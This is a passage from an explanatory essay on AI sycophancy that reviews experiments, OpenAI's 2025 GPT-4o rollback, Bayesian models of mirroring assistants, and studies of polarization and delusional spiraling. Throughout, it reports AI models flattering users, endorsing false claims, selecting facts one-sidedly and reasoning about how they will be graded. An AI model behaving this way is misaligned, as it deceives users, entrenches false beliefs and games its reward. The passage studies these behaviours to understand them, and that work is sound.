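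A second experiment separated approval from agreement. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, wrote replies to users who believed them, and scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply endorsing the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction disagree with the user equally, so the difference in their scores can't come from agreement and shows that good explanations earn approval too.

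Raters and users may approve of the same reply for different reasons. The crowd-workers who judged such replies for Sharma and colleagues were reading answers to someone else and had no misconception of their own to defend. They generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Raters like these may reward an endorsement because it is convincing, whereas Ana may reward it because it takes her side.

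Training on these scores had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to users' preferences and repeated their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, in line with what Yang and colleagues later found in open models.

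According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave users' approval a larger role by adding a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

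OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with changes to memory and data freshness, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode is not a clean test of approval as the target. Still, approval explains the mixture of behaviours better than agreement does. A response that urges an angry user to act on impulse goes beyond agreement, but the user may well give it a thumbs-up.

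OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, and the company said it would add one. Developers have made some progress since. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to overly discouraging "wet blanket" replies. But sycophancy is still easy to produce. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a November 2026 study by University College London for UNESCO, in which researchers repeatedly disputed models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models eventually accepted false claims, and 80% of switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

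But models don't side with users about everything. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes and defends their own selfish, manipulative or reckless behaviour. According to a Bulgarian news report, БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, the chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten. Some gave way in morally grey areas, such as white lies that avoid a quarrel with a partner. These models were at least a year old, but the pattern is what we would expect from Shapira and colleagues' mathematics, since training on ratings changes answers most where the model was undecided. Google's newest Gemini model still falls short of the company's own target for a well-balanced system, according to the same report.

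### Does more agreement win more approval?

If approval is the target, we would expect an assistant to stop becoming more agreeable once further agreement no longer pleases people. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide some evidence about where that point lies. They compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with three others. One was told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with users even at the expense of the facts.

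The instructions greatly changed how the model responded to pressure. After a user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Differences in general knowledge do not explain this gap, since all four versions scored 53% or 54% on a test of it.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, including a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions and rate it on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary version on respect, satisfaction or trust.

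The ordinary assistant therefore seems to sit near the point where extra agreement stops earning approval. It sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one set of questions, where an even-handed assistant would score 50%. The most sycophantic version reached 89.5%, so the ordinary assistant could have agreed much more often. We would expect training on approval to leave an assistant roughly at the ordinary assistant's level, whereas training on agreement alone would have pushed it further.

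This inference depends on the ratings reflecting agreement, and they may not. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Accuracy and ratings also came from different tasks, so the experiment can't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. Cheng and colleagues did find that people rated a sycophantic model above a non-sycophantic one, so it remains disputed whether more sycophancy wins more approval.

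### Continued use

An assistant can please Ana without keeping her as a user. She might give every reply a thumbs-up and still tire of an assistant that never surprises her, or she might close the app because an answer satisfied her. Similarly, OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

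Even if no reward in training measures continued use, a company can still select for it by repeatedly releasing the version that people use most. Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at usage patterns as well as ratings. OpenAI reported only that these users seemed to like the update, so it is unclear whether usage influenced the decision to release it.

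If mirroring served continued use, we might expect people to talk longer with sycophantic versions of an AI. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people exchanged an average of 3.28 messages with the most sycophantic version and 3.57 with the accuracy-first one, and the four versions did not differ significantly. A second study, in which 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, found no significant difference either. But these were short, paid tasks, and neither study measured whether people would have come back the next day. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would be more willing to use the sycophantic model again, though this may not predict whether they would actually return.

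For TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist disputed facts about the climate and then threatened to leave. ChatGPT apologized for being too defensive and reassured the journalist that the claims had merit, but it did not fully concede the argument. Agreement as the only target explains this response poorly. Approval and continued use both fit it, but one informal test isn't enough to distinguish an attempt to keep a customer from a habit of soothing angry people.

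The case for continued use as the common target is weak so far, because there is little evidence that the assistant steers conversations toward it. Continued use could still be a target of the company and its release process together.

### Less disagreement among people

An assistant can produce agreement, approval or continued use one person at a time. Reducing disagreement among people is a different kind of target because it depends on how Ana's views compare with Ben's, and they talk to the assistant in separate chats.

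A little arithmetic shows how the targets conflict. Let $a$ and $b$ be Ana's and Ben's beliefs about the bypass, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the positions that the assistant takes with them. The friction in the two chats is $|r_A-a|$ and $|r_B-b|$, while the size of their dispute is $|a-b|$. If the assistant takes the same position $r$ with both, then

$$|r-a| + |r-b| \ge |a-b|.$$

With Ana at 0.7 and Ben at 0.3, an assistant that takes the same position with both will have a total friction of at least 0.4 across the two chats, whatever that position is. A mirroring assistant can reduce the friction in both chats to zero by taking a different position with each, but Ana and Ben are still 0.4 apart. If the conversations then move them to 0.8 and 0.2, their dispute grows to 0.6 while the assistant still agrees fully with both.

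Naveed and Fain tested something close to this with 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum, each written up from both sides. The ordinary version told both people they were not at fault in 24.6% of the conflicts, and the most sycophantic version did so in 62.7%. Some of these answers may be fair, because people can quarrel without either being to blame, and even the accuracy-first version cleared both people in 19.4% of the conflicts. But the rise to 62.7% seems unlikely to bring the two sides together, since each person would return to the argument having been told they were not at fault.

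Cheng and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. An assistant that aimed to reduce disagreement among people would surely bring up the other person, so this target is the least plausible of the four.

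### A forecast of the user's reaction or a habit

Approval fits the training record best, but it doesn't follow that a trained assistant seeks approval. Training on ratings could produce an assistant that sides with Ana in either of two ways. It might predict her reaction to various replies and choose the one it expects her to like best. Or the words "I'm in favour of the bypass" might make agreeing words more likely, with no prediction of her reaction.

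*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions that each began with a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, and the rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. The models' internal activity was also similar in both cases, which suggests that they did not encode expertise as a relevant fact about the user.

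Wang and colleagues also traced how one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, arrived at its answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which answer the model would have given had it stopped at each layer. The model came to favour the correct answer in the later layers when the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer and shifted toward the user's choice.

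Mirroring looks like a habit that a phrase triggers, but the evidence is less decisive than it seems. The models agreed more often after "I believe" than after "They believe", which we would also expect from an assistant trying to please the user. The result on expertise doesn't rule out that explanation either, since there is no obvious reason why experts should enjoy agreement more than beginners do. It counts mainly against the idea that the models defer because the user might know better.

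Models that reason step by step before answering can take longer to agree with a user. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) studied four small reasoning models. Suggesting a wrong answer was not enough to sway them reliably, so the researchers wrote conversations in which the user first described personal stakes or uncertainty. They then cut off the model's reasoning at each sentence and had it finish 20 times, with and without that sentence. This showed which sentences committed the model to the user's answer.

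They also trained simple classifiers to recognize this commitment from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were right 55–68% of the time at the end of the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing, and 73–78% of the time by the end of the committing sentence. Most of the agreement therefore seems to have built up during the reasoning.

In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked what happens where tectonic plates meet. The correct option was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model first favoured the correct option, then mentioned the destroyed village and said it was leaning toward the user's answer. This reads like concern for the user's feelings, but the story also gave the model a reason to associate the question with tidal waves, which could have led it to the same answer without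 any forecast of how the user would react.

Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes an October 2026 study in which four researchers identified separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each without much affecting the other two. If one forecast of approval directly controlled both flattery and agreement, changing one should have changed the other. A shared forecast might still feed into all three from an earlier stage of processing, but the finding fits a collection of separate habits better.

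The best evidence on the other side is behavioural. Kelley and Riedl found that models became more open to a user's position when they predicted that the user would prefer validation. This resembles the case of Ana enjoying an argument, because the model's reply depends on what it predicts the user wants to hear as well as on what the user believes. Some of the models Kelley and Riedl tested are much larger than those Wang, Duszenko and their colleagues examined, so larger models may have some ability to track approval that the small ones lack.

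### What the trained model learned to pursue

Raters' approval may explain why an assistant sides with Ana even if the assistant isn't trying to win her approval. Similarly, a child who gets sweets for saying "please" may go on saying it out of habit to people who have no sweets. Models seem to do something like this, since those that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested deferred to users even in answers meant for a private grader.

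A model could also learn to pursue the reward itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning shows that a model can predict how its answer will be judged, but not that it does this when it sides with Ana. Experiments that train models on feedback from simulated users can test more directly whether a model learns to act on these predictions.

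Current evidence supports different answers for training and for the trained assistant. Approval is the best candidate for the target of training because it covers agreement, comfort and well-explained corrections. The trained assistant looks more like a collection of habits that tend to earn approval, with some sensitivity in larger models to what a particular user wants. A developer who stopped rewarding approval would remove one source of mirroring, but the assistant might keep agreeing with Ana and Ben until further training changed the habit.

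## If the pushes cancel on average, what remains?

Suppose the residents of Ana and Ben's town never discuss the bypass with one another, so their beliefs change only through talking to the assistant. The earlier example assumed that each conversation moved Ana up by 0.1 and Ben down by 0.1, without explaining how a reply changes a belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) offers an explanation. It models users as Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs as probability theory requires, given what they take the evidence to mean. Even with such users, a mirroring assistant can make nearly everyone more certain while the average belief stays the same.

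### One round with the assistant

Let H1 be the claim that the bypass would do the town more good than harm, and H0 the claim that it wouldn't. The evidence is a set of reports from other towns that built a bypass, each either positive or negative. 60% of reports are positive if H1 is true, and 40% are if H0 is true. A thousand residents initially give H1 a probability of 0.6.

Each resident starts the round by stating one of the two claims to the assistant. They choose in proportion to their beliefs, so 600 state H1 and 400 state H0. The assistant then picks a report to fit the claim, sending a positive one 60% of the time to residents who stated H1 and 40% of the time to those who stated H0. The residents then update their beliefs as if what they received were a fair sample of the reports.

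The chance that a resident gets a positive report is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. By Bayes' rule, the belief in H1 after each kind of report is

$$P(\text{H1} \mid +) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.52} \approx 0.692, \qquad P(\text{H1} \mid -) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.48} = 0.5.$$

About 520 residents rise to 0.692 and 480 fall to 0.5. The new average is $0.52 \times 0.692 + 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, the same as the starting average.

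The assistant still pushed people toward what they had said. Those who stated H1 finished the round at 0.615 on average, and those who stated H0 finished at 0.577. The second group moved further but is smaller, so the two movements cancel.

### Why the average stays put

The cancellation doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let $p(h)$ be a user's belief in hypothesis $h$, let $h^*$ be the hypothesis she states, and let $d$ be the evidence she gets back. If she states hypotheses in proportion to her beliefs, and the assistant samples evidence from the one she stated, then the chance that she sees $d$ is

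$$q(d) = \sum_{h^*} p(h^*)\, p(d \mid h^*) = p(d).$$

Here $p(d)$ is the probability that she would herself have given to seeing $d$. Bayes' rule gives her new belief, and averaging it over everything she might see gives

$$\sum_d q(d)\, p(h \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\, \frac{p(d \mid h)\, p(h)}{p(d)} = p(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h) = p(h).$$

The $p(d)$ terms cancel because the assistant sends each piece of evidence exactly as often as she expects to see it. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible pieces of evidence add up to 1.

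Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the underlying law that nobody can consistently expect new evidence to raise their confidence in a claim. If you are nearly sure that the next observation will support your view, it can raise your confidence only slightly, and the unlikely contrary observation would have to lower it much more.

Ordinarily this law limits only what people may expect, so their beliefs can still shift on average. If H1 is true, fair reports are positive 60% of the time rather than the 52% that the residents expect, so on average their belief in H1 rises. People learn from evidence because the world's frequencies can differ from the ones they expect. The mirroring assistant replaces the world's frequencies with the user's own, so the average belief in H1 stays at 0.6 whether the bypass is a good idea or a bad one.

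### Many rounds

If the conversations continue, with each statement drawn from the resident's current belief, about 60% of the residents end up certain of H1 and about 40% certain of H0.

Any particular run of positive and negative reports is as likely to come from the mirroring assistant as from a machine that tosses a weighted coin once for each resident at the start. The coin picks H1 with probability 0.6 and H0 with probability 0.4, and the machine then sends that resident fair reports from an imaginary world where the chosen claim is true. A long run of fair reports from a world where H1 is true convinces a Bayesian of H1, and the same goes for H0, so the final split must match the coin's probabilities.

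After 100 rounds, about 55% of the residents are more than 95% sure of H1, and about 35% are more than 95% sure of H0. The remaining tenth or so are less sure either way. The average is still 0.6, but the spread has grown from zero toward its limit of 0.24.

At any point, a resident's chance of ending up certain of H1 equals her current belief in it. Someone who reaches 0.9 after a few reports that happen to favor H1 has a 90% chance of ending up certain of it. Early reports and initial opinions therefore strongly affect where people end up. The town's final split reproduces its original beliefs, and the facts about the bypass don't affect it.

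Ana starts at 0.7 and Ben at 0.3, so under this rule there is a 49% chance that they become certain of the views they began with, and a 9% chance that they swap sides. There is a 42% chance that they become certain of the same thing, which puts their average at 0 or 1 even though its expected value is 0.5 throughout. In a town of 10,000 people who start at 0.6, the final average will usually be within 0.01 of 0.6 if everyone's conversations are independent.

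Certainty in either direction could count as one target with several end states, which Flint's definition allows. The average is different because nothing restores it after it changes. If a newspaper article lowered everyone's confidence from 0.6 to 0.5, the assistant would keep the average at 0.5 instead of returning it to 0.6.

### When users state only the likelier view

It may seem odd that a resident who leans toward H1 would tell the assistant H0 four times out of ten. Suppose instead that people always state whichever claim they think likelier. Everyone at 0.6 now states H1, so 60% of them get a positive report, and the average after one round becomes

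$$0.6 \times 0.692 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.615.$$

The assistant hasn't changed its method. The average moved because people rounded their beliefs up when they reported them. If a resident at 0.6 states H1 with probability $s$, the average after the first round is about $0.577 + 0.038s$, which equals 0.6 only when $s$ is 0.6. A resident who always stated H0 to play devil's advocate would drift downward on average.

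The result also depends on how the assistant chooses evidence. Batista and Griffiths's assistant samples reports as if the stated claim were true, so it sometimes sends one that goes against the claim. An assistant that mirrored users more strongly would send a supporting report every time. The table shows what happens to residents who start at 0.6 under several combinations, assuming they always treat the reports as a fair sample.

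| What the user states | What the assistant sends | Average after one round | Share who end up certain of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim in proportion to her current belief | Evidence sampled to fit | 0.600 | 60% |
| The claim she currently finds likelier | Evidence sampled to fit | 0.615 | 67% |
| The claim she found likelier at the start, in every round | Evidence sampled to fit | 0.615 | 100% |
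| Each claim in proportion to her current belief | Always a supporting report | 0.615 | 74% |
| The claim she currently finds likelier | Always a supporting report | 0.692 | 100% |

Only the first row has no drift. The third is perhaps the most worrying, because many people announce a position and then stick to it. In that row, a mild leaning of 0.6 becomes unanimous certainty, even though the assistant doesn't favour the bypass.

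In the lower rows, each person always drifts in the direction they already leaned. If the town has as many people at 0.4 as at 0.6, the two groups drift apart by equal amounts and the town's average stays at 0.5. Net drift can therefore be zero either because each person's expected belief stays still or because equal and opposite groups balance. In the second case, the average moves if one group outnumbers the other.

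The closest evidence on how people really report their beliefs comes from simple choice tasks. "Probability matching" means choosing options in proportion to their chances of being right, rather than always choosing the best one. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, had people guess 240 times which shape would earn them a reward. One shape earned a reward 70% of the time. People picked it on about 70% of their early guesses, as matching predicts, but more often as the task went on. The increase was greater with three shapes than with two.

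Judging uncertain evidence before answering is a closer parallel to stating a belief. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, showed people faint light and dark patches hidden in visual noise and asked which came first. They secretly repeated some trials. People who chose each answer in proportion to their confidence in it would often contradict themselves the second time. Practised observers were more consistent than that, but the results for inexperienced observers were less clear.

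Neither experiment involved telling a chatbot about a political opinion, and people have reasons to be consistent about their politics that don't apply to shapes. Still, both suggest that people's reports fall somewhere between exact matching and always naming the likelier option. That would put the residents' average after one round between 0.600 and 0.615, a small drift that recurs in every round.

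Griffiths's earlier work on how languages pass from one generation to the next shows a similar sensitivity. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about chains of Bayesian learners, each learning from data the previous one produced. Whatever the first learner believed, the chain settles into the learners' shared prior, meaning the expectations they had before seeing any data. The outcome changes if each learner adopts the single most probable hypothesis. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a model of that kind, in which a tiny preference for regular grammar makes languages far more regular than one would expect from the preference alone. Making the preference stronger has no further effect. In both Kirby's model and the town, picking the most likely option at every step amplifies a slight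 leaning.

The analogy is imperfect because a resident of the town becomes certain by carrying her beliefs from one conversation to the next, whereas each learner in a chain starts afresh and so needn't become certain.

Real beliefs may also drift on average even without an assistant. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people sort themselves into ideological groups, and that their opinions often change predictably. An ideal Bayesian's opinions can't change predictably, since her best forecast of her future belief is her present one. If we can predict that Ana will favour the road more strongly next year, then the top row of the table doesn't describe her. The zero in that row is best read as a special case, which shows that mirroring can make people certain without any net drift.

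### An experiment with a number rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect on certainty in an experiment with 557 people. They adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Many people guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In this version the rule was "even numbers". Participants exchanged guesses and examples with an AI agent over three rounds and rated their confidence.

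If the rule is "even numbers" and someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", an agent that samples from her hypothesis might reply with 8, 10, 12. These numbers follow the rule, but they also fit her guess, so they give her no reason to doubt it. A random set of even numbers, such as 40, 6, 18, would refute the guess at once.

The experiment compared five kinds of agent, including an ordinary GPT chatbot without special instructions, agents told to give examples that confirmed the participant's guess or went against it, and one that gave random sequences of even numbers. With the random sequences, 29.5% of participants discovered the rule, compared with only 5.9% with the ordinary chatbot.

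Confidence moved in the opposite direction. On average, it rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 points with the confirming agent. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming agent and 56.8 points with the random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences never found the rule either, but they became less sure of their wrong answer.

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the agent instructed to confirm. Batista and Griffiths set half a standard deviation as the smallest difference that would matter, and could rule out a difference that large in both discovery and confidence. A chatbot can therefore behave like the mirroring assistant in the model without being told to. The experiment doesn't show why, but the chatbot may treat a stated guess as a request for examples of it.

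A rise in confidence is consistent with the earlier result that the average belief doesn't change. The residents who stated H1 also became more confident in it, from 0.6 to 0.615 on average. The changes cancel only when we average belief in one fixed claim across everyone, including those who stated its opposite. The number task has no two opposing groups to compare, so it is evidence about certainty and progress toward the truth, but not about net drift. It is also an abstract puzzle with little at stake, and Batista and Griffiths note that people may hold political beliefs more firmly.

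### How often does the simulated user become certain of something false?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra and colleagues simulate longer conversations and vary how sycophantic the assistant is. The user wants to know which of two claims is true, and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The true claim is H1. In each round, she states an opinion drawn from her current belief, and the assistant replies with a piece of information about the world.

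A number $\pi$ between 0 and 1 sets the assistant's sycophancy (earlier, this symbol stood for policies). With probability $\pi$, the assistant chooses the reply that best supports what the user has just said. Otherwise it replies impartially, choosing at random among the facts it has. The user updates her beliefs on the assumption that every reply is impartial, which is correct only when $\pi = 0$.

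Chandra and colleagues count how often the simulated user becomes extremely confident of the false claim, an outcome they call catastrophic delusional spiraling. If the assistant can make things up, the rate rises to 50% at full sycophancy. This makes sense because a fully sycophantic assistant's replies depend only on what the user says, and the user starts out undecided. The true claim therefore has no advantage over the false one, and about half of the simulated users end up believing each.

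They point out that the simulated assistant has no goal of convincing the user of either side. It supports whatever she says in the current round, even if she said the opposite in the last one, and its rule doesn't consider what she will believe 50 rounds later. The spiral comes from the loop between them. A supportive reply makes her more confident, which makes her more likely to repeat the same opinion and get another supportive reply.

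Real chat logs offer some support for such a loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses logs from people who developed delusional beliefs. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. We can't tell from the logs how common such spirals are, because they come from cases where one occurred. Real spirals may also scatter less evenly than simulated ones, since many of these users came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had made it so, whereas the false beliefs in the simulation follow only from what the user happens to say.

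### Truthful replies and wary users

Chandra and colleagues simulated an assistant that can report only true facts but can choose which ones to mention. Restricting the assistant to true facts lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial assistant, even at $\pi = 0.1$, where the assistant selects facts to please the user only one time in ten. An assistant that never lies can still mislead Ben by telling him about the two towns where a bypass failed and leaving out the five where it worked.

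Experiments on people also suggest that the choice of facts matters. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a study in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. This was mainly because the chatbots presented facts one-sidedly, while validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A developer who removed only the validation might therefore leave most of the effect on beliefs.

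Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but doesn't know how much. She begins with every value of $\pi$ equally likely and tries to learn it along with the answer to her question. She has some evidence about $\pi$, because only a sycophantic assistant's replies depend on what she has just said. In the bypass example, a resident could notice that positive reports follow 60% of her statements of H1 but only 40% of her statements of H0.

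The warning helped a great deal, making false certainty rarer at every level of sycophancy. But when the assistant could make things up, the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upward, because the user can tell when an assistant flatters her that often. An assistant that is sycophantic only some of the time is the most dangerous for a wary user, since she rightly keeps learning from it but can't tell which replies to discount.

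Surprisingly, when the two remedies were combined, an assistant that reports only facts misled a wary user more than one that could invent them, and the rate of false certainty stayed significantly above the baseline from $\pi = 0.2$ upward. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts leaves less evidence than inventing them, so the user finds it harder to detect. These rates are low compared with the 50% for an unsuspecting user, but for a product with a billion users, an extra 0.1% is a million people.

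If the wary user concludes that the assistant always agrees with her, she ignores it and stays near 0.5. She avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the true one.

People may do better than this if they know the conventions of polite conversation. We discount a friend's praise for a dinner without concluding that the friend's opinions are useless. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* similarly argues that an assistant can be sycophantic in form without distorting people's choices on average, provided they know how to decode it. The simulated user has to learn this in one conversation, while real users may already know it. But PsyPost reports that people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they may discount what the disagreeable chatbots say instead of the flattery.

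### What an impartial assistant does to the average

The impartial assistant is the natural comparison, because its choice of what to say doesn't depend on the user's view. Give the thousand residents fair reports instead of mirrored ones, and suppose that H1 is true. After one round, 60% of them have seen a positive report, and the average is

$$0.6 \times 0.692 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.615.$$

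The mirroring assistant produces the same figure when users always state the likelier view. Someone who measured only the average after one round would see the same push toward the bypass in both cases. But if H0 is true, the impartial assistant lowers the average to 0.577, while the mirroring assistant still raises it to 0.615.

Over many rounds, the impartial assistant brings everyone to the same belief. The table adds a third assistant that promotes the road. It chooses reports as if H1 were true, regardless of the facts or who is asking. Residents again start at 0.6, and when they use the mirroring assistant, they state claims in proportion to their current beliefs.

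| Assistant | Certain of H1 in the end, if H1 is true | Certain of H1 in the end, if H0 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 100% | 0% |
| Mirroring | 60% | 60% |
| Promoter of the road | 100% | 100% |

The mirroring assistant is the only one of the three that causes no net drift. It leaves the average at 0.6, while the impartial assistant moves it by 0.4 in one direction or 0.6 in the other. That drift doesn't make the impartial assistant the most dangerous of the three. Consistent influence over a whole population is not in itself a mark of harm, since a good encyclopedia has it too. When H1 is true, the impartial assistant and the promoter send exactly the same mixture of reports, so no study of the residents' beliefs could distinguish them. They differ only when H0 is true, because only the impartial assistant's influence follows the facts.

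The table also suggests comparing the effect of mirroring with that of fair reports. Mirroring leaves the residents' average where it started, which is 0.4 lower than fair reports would have made it if H1 is true and 0.6 higher if H0 is true. In either case, mirroring keeps the town from learning which claim is right and leaves a large minority or a majority certain of a falsehood. Someone who thinks the pushes amount to noise has to explain why this loss is so regular. They could fairly answer that static on a telephone line also keeps people from learning things, even though it has no target.

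The claim that impartial evidence unites people needs some qualification, because the residents in the example all agree on what a positive report means. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that gives more general conditions. Suppose two Bayesians see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question at issue, and neither completely rules out anything the other thinks possible. Then each will be certain in advance that their opinions will converge.

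Nielsen and Stewart show how much these conditions exclude in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. In one of their examples, two polling experts forecast an election between two parties with two candidates each. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. Then both learn who won the primaries. The first expert considers the first party's nominee weak, while the second considers the same nominee the strongest in the field. Their estimates therefore move further apart, to 1/3 and 2/3, even though both received the same news and neither made a mistake.

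This happens whenever the person less confident of a claim takes the evidence to count against it, while the more confident person takes the same evidence to count in its favour. Ana and Ben could easily do this with a report that another town's new bypass filled up with traffic. Ana might conclude that the town badly needed the road, and Ben that new roads attract new cars. An impartial assistant would give both of them the report, and they would disagree more than before.

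Unlimited evidence doesn't always bring two people to agree either. Nielsen and Stewart show that they may disagree forever if one gives zero probability to something the other considers possible. Nielsen and Stewart also stress that the 1962 theorem describes what each person expects rather than what is bound to happen.

An increase in polarization is therefore not a reliable sign of mirroring, just as net drift is not a reliable sign of manipulation. Detecting mirroring still requires comparing how the assistant replies to matched prompts.

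## Do the effects measured on people cancel?

The simulated residents learned about the bypass only from the assistant, and most took its reports at face value. Real people also know things from elsewhere, and even a flattering chatbot may mention something they had overlooked. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is an unusually broad test of how sycophantic chatbots affect people's choices. An ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, while a more sycophantic one hardly changed their choices compared with no chatbot. Relative to the ordinary chatbot, the added sycophancy therefore pushed the two groups apart, moving each by a similar amount.

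### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 US adults each make ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. In others, people decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how strongly to support a law that would raise every household's income by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most choices could affect real payments.

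After reading about a decision, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way they leaned, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". About a third of the time, they went straight to their final choice. Otherwise, they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one, designed to resemble ChatGPT, or one with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. Each chat opened with a ready-made message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning, and participants edited only 14% of these messages before sending them.

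To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up in the conversations. For example, in a job counting digits in tables, the pay is a reason to do more and the tedium is a reason to do less. They had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which considerations the chatbot raised in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points. Claude agreed with human raters 79% of the time, and the human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

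Polarization was the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned "up" and people who had leaned "down". Since the tasks used dollars, hours and percentages, Conlon and Schwardmann divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices among people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. The gap without a chatbot was 1.03 standard deviations. The table shows how the chatbots changed it.

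| Comparison | People leaning up | People leaning down | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, compared with no chat | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic chatbot, compared with no chat | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |
| More sycophantic chatbot, compared with the ordinary one | +0.101 | −0.082 | +0.183 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. It narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the change was at least marginally significant. The gap widened by a comparable amount only in the task about what people would pay for two bags of coffee. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the remaining change of −0.033 was not statistically significant.

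The bottom row is the second row minus the first. Both chatbots talked to people about the same decisions for the same length of time, so the difference isolates the effect of the extra instruction. That instruction moved people further in the direction they already leaned. If equal numbers of people lean up and down, the average choice changes by only about 0.01.

Most of this effect came from GPT-5.2. With that model, the instruction moved the two groups by +0.180 and −0.135, which widened the gap between them by 0.315. With GPT-4o, the groups also moved in opposite directions, but only by +0.022 and −0.031, which widened the gap by 0.053.

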